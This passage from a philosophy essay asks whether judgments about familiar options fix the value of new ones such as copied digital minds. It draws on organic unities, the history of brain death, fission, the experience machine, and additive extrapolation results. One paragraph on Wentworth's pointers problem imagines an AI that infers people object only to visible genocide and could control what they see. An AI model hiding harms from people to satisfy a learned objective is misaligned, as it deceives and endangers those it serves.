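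Arguments about copies could easily involve this fallacy. Suppose a hospital makes an exact copy of one patient, and the copy's life among ordinary people seems as good as anyone else's. It doesn't follow that copying makes no difference in a society where everyone is a copy. Perhaps it matters that some people differ from one another, and copying one patient doesn't change that.

Kagan's criticism shows that a contrast argument needs the further premise that the effects of killing, happiness or copying don't depend on the other features, though it doesn't show that this premise is false. Someone could defend the premise by pointing out that people learn a great deal from comparing pairs of cases, which they couldn't do if every feature interacted with every other. Experiments can test how far ordinary moral judgments fit an additive rule.

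### Redescribing the whole

Zimmerman doubts that malicious pleasure is an organic unity. He first suggests that philosophers may have missed some of its parts. If John's having an inappropriate emotion is a part, and is worth −15, then the values of the parts add up to −10 and there is no surplus. Ross, who accepted organic unities, had already rejected a similar move. He thought the fact that certain elements occur together in a certain relation can't count as one more element. Zimmerman thinks this is less clear for states than for physical objects.

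He prefers to reply that John's being pleased has no value, not even a neutral one. He calls it *evaluatively inadequate*, meaning that the description leaves out too much for the state to have a value. John could be innocently or maliciously pleased, so someone who knows only that he is pleased should not take any attitude towards it for its own sake. The more specific state of John's being pleased at Mary's pain does have a value, of −10. No part of it has a value that this total fails to reflect, so it isn't an organic unity.

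Zimmerman suggests that many people think pleasure as such is good because they confuse being pleased with being *just* pleased, that is, pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Being just pleased may be good, but it isn't part of malicious pleasure, which is inappropriate. The society in the worked example could be making the same mistake. People who say that enjoyment alone is worth 4 are probably imagining harmless human enjoyment, and it isn't clear that a copy would have that.

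Atomists also need a way to avoid counting the same badness twice. If John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar, this whole state is worth −10. But its parts include being pleased at Mary's pain and being pleased at her pain while sitting, each also worth −10, and adding these gives −20. Gilbert Harman, Warren Quinn and Fred Feldman recognised that the sum should include only *basic* values. On Zimmerman's account, a state has basic value if it has value and none of its parts does. Being pleased at Mary's pain is then basic, while the sitting and the cigar add nothing.

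Lemos objects to this account. He argues that if we consider only that one person is pleased and another is in pain, we should prefer the first state to the second, so they can't both lack value. Zimmerman replies that we should prefer the first state for the sake of the fuller states that make it true, not for its own sake. Perrine, in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, argues that the account leads to a contradiction if we accept one plausible assumption about value, and proposes another account of basic value.

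Zimmerman admits that compassion is a harder case. Jane's pain at Mary's suffering seems bad, but many people think that her compassion as a whole is good. He accepts for the sake of argument that the pain has negative value, and suggests that the appropriateness of her emotion may be a further part that outweighs it. He says he has no argument that the values balance in this way, but knows of no good reason to deny it. He claims only that neither malicious pleasure nor compassion is a clear case of an organic unity.

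Even if Zimmerman is right about all of these cases, his reply helps little with new options. It makes value additive by making the basic states more specific. If being pleased at Mary's pain is one basic state, a copy's pleasure at its original's success may be another, and nobody has ever judged that one. We can't add up the values if we don't know one of them. Zimmerman describes a range of possible theories, from one on which every state has a value to one on which only the entire world does, and he suspects that the truth lies somewhere between them. The closer it is to the second, the less we can learn about a new option from past judgments, and if only entire worlds have value, we can learn nothing from them.

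He also concedes that nobody is likely to evaluate the basic states precisely, so judging wholes will remain "a matter of intuition rather than computation". This falls well short of the hope that new options can be valued by calculation.

### An additive rule that fits anything

Brown proves that if we can choose any descriptions as the parts, some additive rule will always give the wholes the values we want. He treats one proposition as part of another if the second entails the first. For example, "snow is white" is part of "snow is white and grass is green". The smallest parts are then the least specific propositions.

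The worked example has four possible societies, and the smallest parts are statements that each rule out one of them. Saying that a society has both enjoyment and friendship is equivalent to ruling out the other three. In Brown's formula, the value of each of these statements is one third of the total value of all four societies, minus the value of the society it rules out.

| Statement about the society | Value if the unjudged society is worth 7 | Value if it is worth 12 |
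|---|---|---|
| It is not the one with neither feature | 4⅔ | 6⅓ |
| It is not the one with enjoyment alone | ⅔ | 2⅓ |
| It is not the one with friendship alone | 1⅔ | 3⅓ |
| It is not the one with both | −2⅓ | −5⅔ |

The values of the first three statements add up to 7 in one column and 12 in the other, as they should. Each column also gives the three familiar societies their values of 0, 4 and 3. So an additive rule can represent the surplus of 5. But we have to know the value of the fourth society before we can fill in even one row, so the rule can't predict that value.

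Brown knows he is working backwards from the wholes, and he isn't trying to predict anything. He argues that additivity doesn't matter for parts of this kind, because these statements can't be true on their own, and nobody has to choose one without choosing a whole. It does matter for parts that can exist separately. A painting might be good because its two halves contrast, although neither half contains the contrast. The painter could cut it in two, so the value of each half matters. Brown thinks organic unities may be quite common among wholes with separable parts. The members of a society can also exist separately, and a central question in population ethics is whether a society's value depends only on their welfare.

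Oddie's way of restoring additivity is more restrictive, which makes it more useful for prediction. He describes people by their virtue and whether they get what they deserve, rather than by their virtue and happiness. Virtuous people deserve to be happy, and vicious people deserve to be unhappy. If virtue is worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, the sums are Brown's four values of 6, 4, 2 and 0. Someone who had learned from human cases how much desert is worth could apply that value to a copy without having judged any copies.

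But this method works only if the four possible outcomes can be divided into two pairs with the same total, as in the example of virtue and happiness, where 6 + 0 = 4 + 2. The societies worth 0, 3, 4 and 12 can't be divided this way because their total, 19, is odd, so no redescription of this kind removes the surplus. Brown objects that Oddie's restriction is arbitrary. It may be, if the aim is to define additivity, but a rule that could fit any values would not help anyone estimate a missing one. Even when a redescription works, people have to find the right feature. They recognised that desert matters by judging cases of undeserved happiness, so they learned about the interaction before they could redescribe it.

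### What the numbers mean

We can claim that a whole is worth more than the sum of its parts only if our scale of value has a real zero, as Brown points out. Suppose that four societies are worth 0, 4, 3 and 7, so that the last is worth the sum of the two before it. If we move the zero so that each value rises by 10, the last is worth 17 and the two before it add up to 27. The societies haven't changed, but the last now looks like an organic unity. This is a serious problem for Moore's definition, because it is hard to say which society would have a value of exactly zero.

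This problem is less serious for the notion of an interaction. Adding friendship increases the value by 3 whether or not there is enjoyment, and this is true on both scales. To say this, we need to compare differences in value, but we don't need a zero point.

If people can only rank societies, most of the problem disappears, along with most of the information. The values 0, 4, 3 and 12 give the same ranking as 0, 4, 3 and 7, so the surplus of 5 has no meaning. Reversals, where a feature makes some wholes better and others worse, are still meaningful. Happiness makes things better for a virtuous person and worse for a vicious one, and this remains true under any change of scale that keeps the ranking. If the society with both features were worth −3, adding friendship would improve a society without enjoyment but worsen one with it. Reversals are the most dangerous interactions for someone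 who decides by adding up features, because they make even the ranking wrong.

### Wholes that nobody has encountered

Every example in this debate involves a familiar kind of whole. If Moore's judgments about these examples are right, they show that the value of a whole isn't always the sum of the values its parts have in isolation. They don't show how often the sum is wrong, because philosophers look for exceptions and don't collect the many cases in which adding the values works well enough.

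Some of Moore's examples extend to new options. Malicious pleasure, compassion and the enjoyment of beauty are all responses to an object, and the value in each case seems to depend on whether the response suits the object. Someone who has learned this pattern from humans can reasonably conclude that a digital mind's delight in another's suffering is bad, even if no such mind has ever existed. The most defensible version of the first view already allows for known interactions like this one, so Moore's examples support that version as much as they support his own view.

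The distinctness of a society's members is different, because no pattern in the examples shows what happens to the value of friendship when all the friends are copies of one person. People learned that malicious pleasure is bad by judging malicious pleasure, not by working it out from the values of pleasure and pain. If copying creates or destroys value in some new way, Moore's view implies that people would have to discover this by judging the society itself, or a good enough description of it.

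Without such a judgment, someone might still use the sum of 7 as a best guess. This is reasonable if the surplus is as likely to be −5 as +5, since the expected value is then 7. But the society itself would be worth either 2 or 12, and Moore's principle gives no reason to think the range is that narrow.

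## The view that new options separate features that always occurred together

Even if Moore was wrong about organic wholes and every feature adds the same value wherever it occurs, past judgments might not determine the value of a new option that has only one of two features people have always judged together. People who have always agreed may then disagree about the new option, and a person may be unable to tell from their own past judgments which feature mattered to them.

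### Two rules that agree until the features separate

Judgments like those in the earlier example of enjoyment and friendship leave the weights open, and they can also leave open which of two options is better. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have had the same level in every case that anyone has judged. An additive rule says that V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. When both features have the level t, this becomes V = (w₁ + w₂)t, so the judgments determine only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 4, weights of 3 and 1 fit every judgment, and so do weights of 1 and 3.

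| Option | x₁ | x₂ | Value with weights 3 and 1 | Value with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Familiar | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| New option A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| New option B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The two rules rank A and B in opposite orders. The values they assign to an option differ by 2(x₁ − x₂), which is 0 in every familiar case and grows with the gap between x₁ and x₂. Weights of 5 and −1 also fit the familiar cases, but they make B worse than an option with neither feature.

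Features rarely coincide perfectly. If x₁ and x₂ usually differ by about 0.1, the two rules usually differ by about 0.2, so a large enough set of judgments could tell them apart. But if people's ratings of the same case vary by 1 from one day to the next, this would take many judgments. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the features, so features that differ by a tenth as much require a hundred times as many judgments for the same precision.

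Someone could also ask people to choose between A and B. One answer would show which weight is larger, and a few more questions would show roughly how much larger. This works if people already have an answer, or can form a reliable one, when they first meet the separated features. The definition of death is the best real case for studying whether they do.

### What ventilators separated

Before the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart did not beat for long after the brain had stopped working. The brain needs blood, and breathing needs signals from the brain, so when either the heart or the brain failed, the other soon failed too. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025), a history of the American debate, describes how mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping blood circulating in patients who would never wake up or breathe for themselves again.

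Every earlier judgment about who was dead was consistent with both "the circulation has stopped for good" and "the brain has stopped for good." The new patients met only the second condition. Whether they were dead was more than a question of terminology, because doctors stop treating a dead patient and surgeons may take the organs.

In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. Its criteria included no brainstem reflexes, no unaided breathing and no electrical activity on a brain recording. According to Clinton, the committee's main reasons were the burden on patients and families and the cost to the health system. The change also helped transplant surgeons, who could remove organs that still had a blood supply.

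Lawmakers then gave different answers. In 1970 Kansas became the first state to recognise brain death by statute, at the request of a university transplant programme. The statute defined death in two ways, one based on circulation and one on the brain, and mentioned organ transplants. The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass objected that it seemed to create two kinds of death, with a separate standard for organ donors. In 1975 the American Bar Association proposed a definition based on the brain alone, although doctors still pronounced most patients dead by checking the heart and lungs. By 1980 several model statutes were in use, and people worried that a patient could be legally dead in one state but not in another.

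The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980 and 1981, was meant to end this. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Clinton counts 37 states where it is now law. New Jersey still differs. People there with a religious objection to brain death can require doctors to judge death by the heart and lungs instead, according to *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*. So if two patients are in the same physical condition, one can be legally dead and the other legally alive because of their religious beliefs.

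Since then, features that the act's own definition groups together have also occurred separately. Some patients who meet the usual tests for brain death may still release hormones from the brain, and Scientific American notes that no country requires doctors to check for this. The act requires the loss of *all* brain functions, so such a patient arguably isn't dead under its definition. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes one proposal to let doctors declare these patients dead anyway, and another to define death as the permanent loss of consciousness, unaided breathing and brainstem reflexes.

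*The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) also lists the question of whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible". Roughly, a loss of function is irreversible if nobody could restore it, and permanent if it will not return, perhaps because nobody will try to restore it. The difference hardly mattered until doctors became good at restarting hearts.

The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US bishops' conference objected to one draft of the revision, saying it would replace whole brain death with "partial brain death" (NCBC and USCCB 2023). In the autumn of 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, paused the revision indefinitely because it feared that views about death were too diverse for many states to adopt a new text.

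### Whether people discovered the answer or chose it

Some participants in this debate thought the answer was implicit in how people had always thought about death. Clinton describes a proposal by James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert that all death is the death of the brain. They thought a person dies when the brain can no longer integrate the workings of the body, and that a stopped heart had only ever been a sign of this.

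The philosopher Robert Veatch also looked for what had always been essential, but he thought it was consciousness. On his view, someone who has permanently lost consciousness is dead even if they still breathe unaided. Paul Byrne and his colleagues thought that only the destruction of the brain was enough, since nobody could prove that a lost function would never return. All of these accounts fit nearly every death people had judged before ventilators, so those deaths couldn't show which account was right.

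The philosopher Richard Roelofs thought people could decide whether to treat brain death as death without settling whether it really is death. The presidential commission that endorsed the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1981 took a similar approach, avoiding the deeper question partly because an answer might have reduced support for the act. Its endorsement looks much more like a decision to treat brain death as death than a discovery that it is.

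Still, old values did rule out some answers. A conscious patient on a heart-lung machine is obviously alive, so being alive can't require a natural heartbeat. Roelofs pointed out that nobody doubts that a frog survives the loss of its higher brain, and asked why humans should be different. Elizabeth Linehan, replying to Veatch, said that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person. These arguments apply familiar judgments to the new patients and persuaded most people to reject Veatch's view. They did much less to show whether a body with a beating heart and no working brain was alive.

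During this period, being alive also became separable from having to be treated. In the late 1960s there was no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator, so doctors seemed obliged to go on treating any patient who was alive. In 1976 the courts decided in the Quinlan case that someone acting for a patient could refuse life-sustaining treatment. Families could then end treatment without anyone having to decide whether the patient was already dead, which greatly weakened one of the Harvard committee's reasons for redefining death.

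The history best fits the view that old values constrained the choice but did not settle it. The committee's practical motives are weak evidence for this, since people can have a practical reason to look for an answer that already exists. Better evidence is that well-informed people have disagreed for more than fifty years, often while agreeing about the patient's condition. But each person's own values could still have settled the question, so the disagreement shows only that their shared verdicts about ordinary deaths did not commit them all to the same answer about the new patients.

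### Surviving without being the same person

Philosophers have devised cases that separate features more sharply than medicine has. Derek Parfit asked what would happen to him if surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body and both people woke up with his memories and character. Merricks (1997), in *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time*, quotes the three answers Parfit considered: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two people, or he survives as both.

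Parfit rejected all of these answers. The original person would survive if only one half of his brain were transplanted successfully, and a second success could hardly kill him. Neither of the two resulting people is a better candidate than the other to be him. And if they go on to live separate lives, it is hard to see how both could be him. Parfit concluded that a question about personal identity need not have a true answer.

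In ordinary survival, someone in the future has your memories and character, and that person is you. These two features have always occurred together, but fission may separate them. Suppose ordinary survival is worth 10. If only the memories and character matter, fission is also worth about 10. If only identity matters, fission may be worth 0, the same as death. A person's lifelong wish to survive is consistent with both valuations.

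In *Impersonal Identity*, McGinn finds nothing paradoxical about survival without identity. He says that cutting a cake doesn't destroy it, although the cake isn't identical to any of the slices. This may describe fission correctly, but someone could accept it and still dread the operation. Parfit thought that people should care less about identity. In *A Response* (1987), he says that most of us have strong but false beliefs about our own continued existence, and that giving them up might change some of our emotions and moral principles. If so, thinking about cases that separate features can change the weight a person gives to each feature as well as reveal it.

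### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, separates how a life feels from what happens in it. The machine would give you any experience you wanted. You would think you were making a friend or writing a great novel while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. People who enjoy a friendship usually have a friend, so their ordinary choices don't show whether they want the friend or only the enjoyment. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and concluded that something besides experience matters to them.

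The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010. He asked people to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine, and then asked whether they would want to leave. Many chose to stay, and their answers depended on what they were told about the real life waiting for them. This suggests that people refuse to enter the machine partly because they are attached to the life they have.

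In Nozick's question, people choose between a real, familiar life and an unreal, unfamiliar one, so they could refuse the machine because it is unreal or because it is unfamiliar. In De Brigard's question, they choose between an unreal, familiar life and a real, unfamiliar one. A thought experiment that separates one pair of features can tie together another pair, and only a further variation shows this. Later experiments by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven also suggest this, since people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine.

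The machine is also less novel than it looks, because ordinary life contains milder versions of it. A man may be happy with friends who secretly despise him, and most people would say that his life is worse than he thinks. Such judgments are evidence that people value real friendship, whatever their reaction to electrodes. When ordinary life includes even a few cases that separate the relevant features, past judgments can help people value the new option, but there are no such cases for fission.

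### Sympathy from a machine

A kind and fitting reply to someone's troubles always used to come from a person who could care about them, but researchers can now separate the reply from the ability to care. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them.

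In one of the studies, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. Those who thought a human wrote it rated it as more empathic than those who thought an AI did. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a class project that has not been peer reviewed, found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations with 272 participants and a different AI model. Both of Zhao's groups gave the replies average ratings above 8 out of 10, so the words themselves clearly mattered a lot, whoever participants thought had written them.

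In the nine studies, the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also felt less supported when they suspected that an AI had helped the supposed human. When they wanted emotional engagement, people consistently chose a human. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately.

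One explanation is that people value another person's care in itself, and had never needed to distinguish it from caring words. Another is that the label changes how they read the words. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* describes a small study of trainee therapists that supports the second explanation. The trainees preferred the AI's therapy transcripts for empathy until they learned which ones it had written, then gave the human transcripts much higher scores for both empathy and factual correctness. A label can't change whether a statement is correct, though readers might treat it as evidence. The effect is concentrated on shared feeling and care, which fits the first explanation better, and both are probably partly true.

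Yin's *AI vs. Human Empathy* describes an experiment that varied both the real source of a message and the source readers were told. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, nobody in the "human" group received human care, though they believed they had. If what people value is actual care, these participants gave a higher rating to something they didn't get. The studies therefore measure the value of believing that someone cares, which in ordinary life goes with actual care but isn't the same thing.

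### Whether verdicts on strange cases are reliable

Some philosophers think we should not trust verdicts on cases like fission. W. V. Quine objected in 1972 that words have only the force that past needs have given them, so there may be no answer to what counts as the "same person" in unprecedented circumstances. Kathleen Wilkes raised a related worry in 1988. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes her worry that imaginary worlds can be so remote from ours that applying our concepts to them is "like throwing darts in the dark". She wanted philosophers to use only cases that scientific theory allows.

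Tamar Gendler's version explains how the mistakes could arise. According to *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity*, she argues that people don't apply the concept of a person by checking necessary and sufficient conditions. In ordinary life they can rely instead on features that nearly always accompany being the same person. When they consider an imaginary case that separates those features, they keep relying on them and make mistakes. In the worked example, this corresponds to someone who has used x₁ as a guide to x₂ all their life and now reports a confident verdict on A.

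The same article objects that Gendler mishandles her central example. Muñoz-Corcuera (2017), in *Thought experiments in personal identity*, calls Wilkes's position "deeply problematic" and proposes to understand thought experiments as mental models instead. Beck, in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, defends the brain transplant cases against Wilkes and Marya Schechtman, who argued that the cases seem to support a psychological account of identity only because they leave out so much detail. Parfit agreed with some of the objections to bizarre examples. But he used his cases partly to find out what people believe about themselves, and confused verdicts can be good evidence that those beliefs are confused.

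Brain death provides a further reply. In 1900, a body with a beating heart and no working brain would have sounded as strange as fission does now, and a cautious philosopher might have refused to discuss it. But doctors in 1968 had to either keep treating such patients or stop, and either choice implied a view about what they owed them. If someone builds a society of copied minds, people will also need a verdict, however unreliable, and it seems better to have thought about the case beforehand.

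This reply shows that people need verdicts on separated cases, but not that their verdicts are reliable. Gendler's objection therefore weakens the evidence from fission and the experience machine about what people value, since their reactions may be mistakes. But it also removes the easiest way to find the missing weights, which was to ask people to choose between A and B. If Gendler is right, their answers could be as poor a guide as their past judgments.

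### Measures that come apart at the extremes

The features in the worked example were exactly equal until they separated. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2015) shows that features that are only correlated diverge most visibly at the top. For example, the tennis players with the fastest serves are very good, but they aren't the best players.

Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 people are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Their totals are about 5.5 and 6, so the richest person will probably come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

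The expected gap grows with the extremity of the case. If two measures have a correlation of 0.5, someone who is 2 standard deviations above average on one will on average be 1 above on the other, and someone who is 4 above will be 2 above. (Lewis gives the last pair of figures for an R-squared of 0.5, but they are correct for a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to an R-squared of 0.25.)

He doesn't think this has much practical importance. If you can only observe height, you should still bet that a man of 6'11" is better at basketball than a man of 6'4". Likewise, someone who chooses among ordinary human lives by how enjoyable they are will usually choose good ones. But this works only if the new cases come from the population in which the correlation holds. Among humans, enjoyment goes with friendship partly because friends make people happy. If engineers raise a digital mind's enjoyment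 directly, the human correlation gives no reason to expect its friendships to be any better.

Others have extended Lewis's point from measurements to concepts such as happiness. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from the worst possible to the best have put Scandinavian countries at the top, while Latin American countries have done better in surveys of positive emotion. A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases of happiness and unhappiness, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and both measures fit these cases. Two people could learn the word from the same cases, agree about almost everyone they met, and still disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

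The divergence could be much worse for morality as a whole. Utilitarians and religious traditionalists both approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But with unlimited power over matter, a utilitarian might want to fill space with simple creatures in permanent bliss, which the traditionalist would find abominable. Lewis's strongest servers are still very good tennis players, whereas here the best outcome by one standard is among the worst by the other, as if the true weights were 5 and −1.

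### When the categories themselves break up

The discussion so far assumes that people can at least name the features that new options separate. Stuart Armstrong calls the more general problem model splintering, which happens when someone replaces a rough model of the world with a finer one, and a single category in the old model corresponds to several in the new one. For example, chemists who know only the ideal gas law can ignore whether a litre of gas is nitrogen or oxygen, but with a better theory they have to ask. Preferences expressed in the old categories can splinter in the same way.

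Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person's preferences could be very strong but still underdefined, because loyalty to Croatia, communism or Yugoslavia would have led to much the same choices at the time. When the country broke up in the early 1990s, the person had to choose between these loyalties, and their earlier conduct might not have shown which they would choose.

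Armstrong wants AI systems to detect when this happens and to become cautious or ask for guidance. He also distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. Asking more questions helps only with the first kind. If the Croatian in 1985 had a settled order of loyalties, a good interviewer could have found it. Otherwise, the Croatian's answer would have been a new decision.

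An AI can face the same problem with its own goals. In 2011 Peter de Blanc used the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent defines its goal in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a better model that lacks those terms. He looked for ways to translate the goal by matching the states of the old model to states of the new one that behave as similarly as possible. This is sensible when one match is clearly better than the rest. But suppose an agent's goal is to keep people alive, and its old model has only the states "alive" and "dead". A patient on a ventilator with no brain function resembles the living in some ways and the dead in others, so the agent needs to know which similarities matter before it can translate the goal.

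In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses the related difficulty of what human values refer to. He imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. Pictures of mass graves rank low, but many worlds contain a genocide that the pictures don't show, and those worlds rank as high as peaceful ones. The AI concludes that the person objects only to genocides that appear in the news. "No genocide" and "no visible genocide" fit these rankings equally well, but an AI that can control what people see can separate the two.

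Wentworth thinks the deeper problem is that people care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is really happy. These things are variables in a person's own model of the world, and some of them may correspond to nothing outside it. For example, a person might sincerely want ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses this person's model will predict the world badly, but a more accurate model contains no ghosts, so the wish would refer to nothing in it.

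He doesn't think every case is hopeless. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different model could recognise it, because looking at one tree gives information about others. Friendship may be like this. If loyalty, understanding and shared history tend to occur together in digital minds too, an AI would have good reason to apply the human concept to them. If they don't, it would have to know which of these features people had cared about.

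Engineers can sometimes collect the missing evidence. The robots described earlier do this for coffee mugs by asking about underspecified features, and Rubin and colleagues did something similar for sympathy by changing only the label. The test with language models, in which a user's values and preferred style always went together, shows why engineers should collect such evidence before they rely on a model's predictions. But these methods find weights that people already have, or can form when they see the options. In 1968 a pollster could easily have asked the public whether a patient with a beating heart and no brain function was alive, but the resulting percentage would not have shown whether respondents were reporting a value they already held or making up their minds.

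## When a judgment about an unseen combination can be computed

If the combining rule is additive, the judgments people have already made determine the exact value of some options that nobody has judged and leave the value of others completely open. Machine learning researchers have worked out which options fall into each group, depending on which combinations people have judged.

### What additivity saves

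The earlier count of judgments, for features that are only present or absent, extends to features with several levels. If there are 5 features and each has 5 levels (for example, five possible lengths of life), there are 5⁵ = 3,125 options.

Five attributes with 5 levels each make 3,125 possible options, but an additive rule needs only 21 numbers to value them all. One number is the value of a baseline option, which has the first level of every attribute. Each attribute then needs 4 more numbers, for how much its other levels add or subtract compared with the first, and 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. Under this rule, 21 well-chosen judgments determine the values of the other 3,104 options. With 10 attributes of 5 levels, there are almost ten million options, and an additive rule needs 41 numbers.

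If pairs of attributes can interact, the count rises from 21 to a still manageable 181, because each of the 10 pairs among 5 attributes adds 4 × 4 = 16 numbers.

### How the arithmetic works

Write v(1,0) for the value of a society with enjoyment but no friendship, v(0,1) for one with friendship but no enjoyment, and so on. Under an additive rule,

v(1,1) = v(1,0) + v(0,1) − v(0,0)

In the worked example this gives 4 + 3 − 0 = 7. The last term subtracts the value of the baseline society, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice.

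The three judgments have weights of +1, +1 and −1, which add up to 1, so their weighted sum is an affine combination. A weighted average is the special case in which no weight is negative, and a weighted average of 0, 4 and 3 can't be more than 4. The formula gives 7, which is better than anything people have judged, and this answer is exact if the rule is additive.

Because the weights add up to 1, the formula also avoids the problem of the missing zero point, which affects a plain sum of the two societies' values.

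Because of the negative weight, this formula's prediction has a larger random error than the individual judgments, whereas an average of the three would have a smaller one. If each judgment is typically off by 1, the prediction is typically off by about 1.7, the square root of 3.

### Which unseen options the judged ones determine

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for finding the options that this arithmetic can reach. The method represents each option as a row of 0s and 1s, with one slot for every level of every attribute. If the slots stand, in order, for no enjoyment, enjoyment, no friendship and friendship, then the society with enjoyment alone is (0, 1, 1, 0), the one with friendship alone is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the one with neither is (1, 0, 1, 0). Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which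 is the society with both.

An additive rule assigns a number to each slot and adds the numbers for the slots that contain a 1. So if a new row is an affine combination of judged rows, its value is the same combination of the judged values. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all such options the *discrete affine hull* of the judged ones.

With two attributes, the hull is easy to see in a table. Suppose that people have judged six of sixteen possible societies, which differ in who the members are and how long they live. The six judgments are in plain type, the values that additivity determines are in bold, and question marks stand for undetermined values.

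| | 40 years | 80 years | One day | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6 | 8 | ? | ? |
| Humans with altered brains | **5** | 7 | ? | ? |
| Varied digital minds | ? | ? | 2 | 6 |
| Copied digital minds | ? | ? | 1 | **5** |

Each bold value is the fourth corner of a square whose other three corners people have judged. For example, 6 + 7 − 8 = 5. We can't fill in the question marks this way, because no judgment links the top left of the table to the bottom right. If the two digital rows contribute 10 more than we thought, and the last two columns contribute 10 less, all six judgments still fit, but the value of varied digital minds who live for 80 years is 10 higher. Mahajan and colleagues use this kind of shift to prove that no method can guarantee correct answers outside the hull, even when the structure is known to be additive.

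One more judgment would be enough to fill in the whole table. If people judge that varied digital minds who live for 80 years are worth 9, then digital minds add 1 compared with humans, and we can compute the nine remaining gaps, including the two bold ones. The predicted value for copied minds who live for 40 years is 6. That prediction combines five judgments, so its typical error is about 2.2 times that of a single judgment.

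Links of this kind can be drawn as a diagram, with the levels of one attribute in a left column, the levels of the other in a right column, and a line between two levels whenever some judged option has both. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Dong and Ma (2023) had already shown, in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, that additive functions can extrapolate if this diagram is connected, meaning that one can follow the lines from any level to any other. In the example, the diagram is in two separate pieces until someone judges the seventh society.

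Dong and Ma also prove a result for models that add up terms, each of which can be any function of its own group of features. Such a model extrapolates if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost perfectly predictable from a weighted sum of the others. Data in which the number of minds always equals the number of different people don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that a model trained on them would extrapolate to copies. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized, but some assumption is necessary, since, as they point out, even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the range of its training data.

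Few judgments are needed if someone chooses the options at random. For 5 attributes of 5 levels, the bound that Mahajan and colleagues derive comes to about 76 random options on average before the hull contains all 3,125. But the human societies people know were not chosen at random from a list of possible ones. They are concentrated in one corner of the table, and more judgments from that corner, however many, would not fill in the question marks.

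Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether assuming an additive structure helps in practice. In one test, a program had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with water or land in the background, after the researchers had removed one of the four combinations from its training data. They measured accuracy on whichever combination the program handled worst, and averaged the results over the four possible removals. Ordinary training reached 43 per cent. Their method, which assumes that each attribute contributes a separate term to the log-probability of an image, apart from a normalising factor, reached 79 per cent. With all four combinations in the training data it reached 86 per cent, so the assumption made up for much of the missing data but not all of it. These tests measure recognition, where the right answers are known, whereas judgments of value have no known right answers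 to be checked against.

### What flexible models do with an unseen pair

In these results the researcher imposes the additive rule. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models are not given this rule and can fit any set of training judgments, including those with interactions, yet they compute the value of a new pair only by adding values for its features.

Training gives each training case a coefficient. The model computes its answer to a new case by multiplying each coefficient by the similarity between its training case and the new one, then adding the results.

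Second, Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the model has a *compositionally structured representation*, in which the similarity between two cases depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. They regard this as the best case for generalisation because the components are already separate, so the model doesn't have to discover them. They also show that a very wide neural network with random weights preserves this structure.

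Third, similarity of this kind is a sum of parts. Suppose two societies have a similarity of 0 if they share no level, 0.4 if they share one and 1 if they share both. Then sharing the enjoyment level contributes 0.4, sharing the friendship level contributes 0.4, and sharing the exact pair adds another 0.2. The model's answer is likewise the sum of a number for each component and a number for the exact pair.

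Fourth, only training cases that have an exact pair can contribute to the number for that pair. No training case has a new pair, so its number is 0, leaving only the sum of the two component numbers.

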